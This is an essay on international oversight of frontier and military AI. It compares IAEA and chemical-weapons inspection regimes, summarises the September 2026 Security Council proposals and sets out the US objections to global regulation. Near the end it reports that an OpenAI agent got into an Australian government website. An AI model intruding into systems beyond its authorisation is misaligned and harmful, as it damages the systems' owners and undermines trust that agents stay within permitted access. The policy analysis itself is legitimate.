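Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme close to buildings that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited, and they did not discover it until after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, the agency's board approved a new agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors access to more places, including undeclared ones, in the countries that accept it. If the agency finds a violation, its board of 35 governments can report the case to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action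 against the offender. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The larger difficulty for military AI is that the agency does not inspect the weapons programmes of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. These states give it access only to civilian sites they choose. Under a similar arrangement for AI, inspectors would visit data centres in Brazil and Kenya but not inspect the Pentagon or the People's Liberation Army (PLA). This might keep the number of competitors small, which the leading states would like, but it would not slow the race between those states.

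A fairer model is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects all its members under the same rules. Its inspectors watched both Russia and the United States destroy their declared stocks. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, though none ever has, and Syria kept back part of its arsenal when it joined in 2013. The great powers accepted these inspections when they no longer valued chemical weapons much, but they value military AI more every year, and the techniques for inspecting it are mostly still at the research stage.

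An agency could start small by developing inspection methods, training inspectors from many countries and testing equipment at civilian data centres whose owners volunteer. It would then be ready if a frightening accident changed governments' minds, as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme did for the IAEA's members.

### Proposals to the Security Council in September 2026

On 23 September 2026, at France's invitation, four experts and executives told the Council what they wanted governments to do about frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, which private companies develop. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the meeting was the Council's first specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI. None of the speakers' main proposals was a limit on autonomous weapons.

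Bengio asked for the most in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He wanted states to agree that no company or country should develop AI that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe before training it and again before releasing it. They would need a licence, as makers of medicines and aircraft do, and liability insurance. He rejected the companies' excuse that they are trapped in a race, saying their own choices had created it.

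Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted to begin with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which he thought every state could support (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*). Such a ban would add little to existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop these weapons by any means, and Security Council resolution 1540 requires all states to stop private groups from doing so. The ban would be more useful if it specified what governments should require of AI companies, such as testing models for dangerous biological knowledge before release. The United States might accept it, since in September 2025 President Trump proposed an AI system to verify compliance with the convention.

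The table lists the speakers' proposals on three practical questions. Its main sources are Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and the speakers' own texts.

| Speaker | Common tests | Incident reporting | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Scientific Panel | Proof of safety before training and release | A common definition and a shared mechanism | Independent experts, with licences for developers |
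| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks | Fast reporting and classification, with secure channels for sharing threats | Strong evidence from companies that systems are safe |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Global standards for testing loss of control and misuse | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | Systems that let states assess models and check commitments |
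| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Global monitoring standards | Mandatory sharing of the full record of an agent's actions | More openness about models |
| United Kingdom | Rigorous testing and one set of global standards | Better preparation for incidents | Government access to what companies are doing |
| China | Stronger regulation | Emergency response across borders | No specific proposal |
| United States | Sharing of good practice | No new global system | No global regulator |

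Agreement was widest on incident reporting. Altman, Amodei and Bengio all wanted a common way to report incidents, and the United States and China announced their own channel the same week. Other governments would learn the most from Delangue's version, because outsiders can use the full record of an agent's actions to work out what went wrong. That record would also show attackers how the intrusion worked, so someone would have to decide what to remove from it.

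British ministers have since taken the standards to other forums. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the leading companies had offered governments a view of their work and that both sides should follow through. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's aims, including prompt incident reports and independent expert checks on developers. The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China and Russia, but its leaders' agreements are not legally binding.

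### Capability thresholds and the military

Two days before the Council met, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Guterres welcomed the idea. This call is also non-binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that it specifies no thresholds and that 22 leaders endorsed it, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France.

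Such an institution would deal with civilian models, but its announcements would matter to armed forces. If it called governments together because a commercial model had broken into a copy of a well-defended power grid, every defence ministry would learn at once that the capability was real. In the two-state model, that raises p to 1, the value at which racing is most advantageous. A meeting meant to slow development could therefore start a rush unless governments had agreed beforehand what they would do when a model crossed the threshold. They could, for instance, commit to repairing the exposed systems first and giving each other access to the test.

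Rules for companies also tend to exempt military uses. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI leaves out national defence. These exemptions make civilian rules easier for governments to accept. If Bengio's licences had the same exemption, a company could lose permission to sell a dangerous model to the public and still supply it to an army. Other governments would at least learn from common tests what the model could do before the army adapted it. They would learn nothing from those tests about a small targeting model that a drone manufacturer had trained itself.

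### The American case against global governance

American officials reject most of these institutions in principle. Michael Kratsios told the Council that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme of control, MeriTalk reports. Their objection rests on more than a wish to stay ahead of China.

If each country makes its own laws, as Kratsios recommends, voters can remove legislators who regulate badly, and legislators can repeal a rule that turns out to be wrong. A treaty that changes only by consensus is much harder to correct. Governments talked in Geneva for twelve years before they agreed on a working description of an autonomous weapon. Any detailed rule they had written in 2014 would have predated almost all of today's AI.

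Rules also constrain some governments more than others. In a country with a free press and independent courts, a government that breaks a treaty is likely to be exposed, while the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme for years after promising not to have one. A global regulator would also hold a great deal of power, and hostile governments would have a say in how it was used. Kratsios proposed instead that states build up their own expertise and share what works. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that his government has, among other steps, tested new models with the leading companies and set up a clearinghouse for fixing software flaws.

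This is a serious argument against a world body that licenses companies, but it is weaker when the harm crosses a border. On the day of the debate, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express. Australians have no vote in the country whose laws govern OpenAI, and good Australian laws would not have stopped the agent.

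Congress can regulate American companies and the Pentagon, but it cannot limit China's military. If the United States wants China to accept a limit on military AI, it will have to offer one in return and find a way to verify both. Arms control treaties are bargains of this kind between sovereign states, and American administrations of both parties have signed them without giving power to a global regulator.
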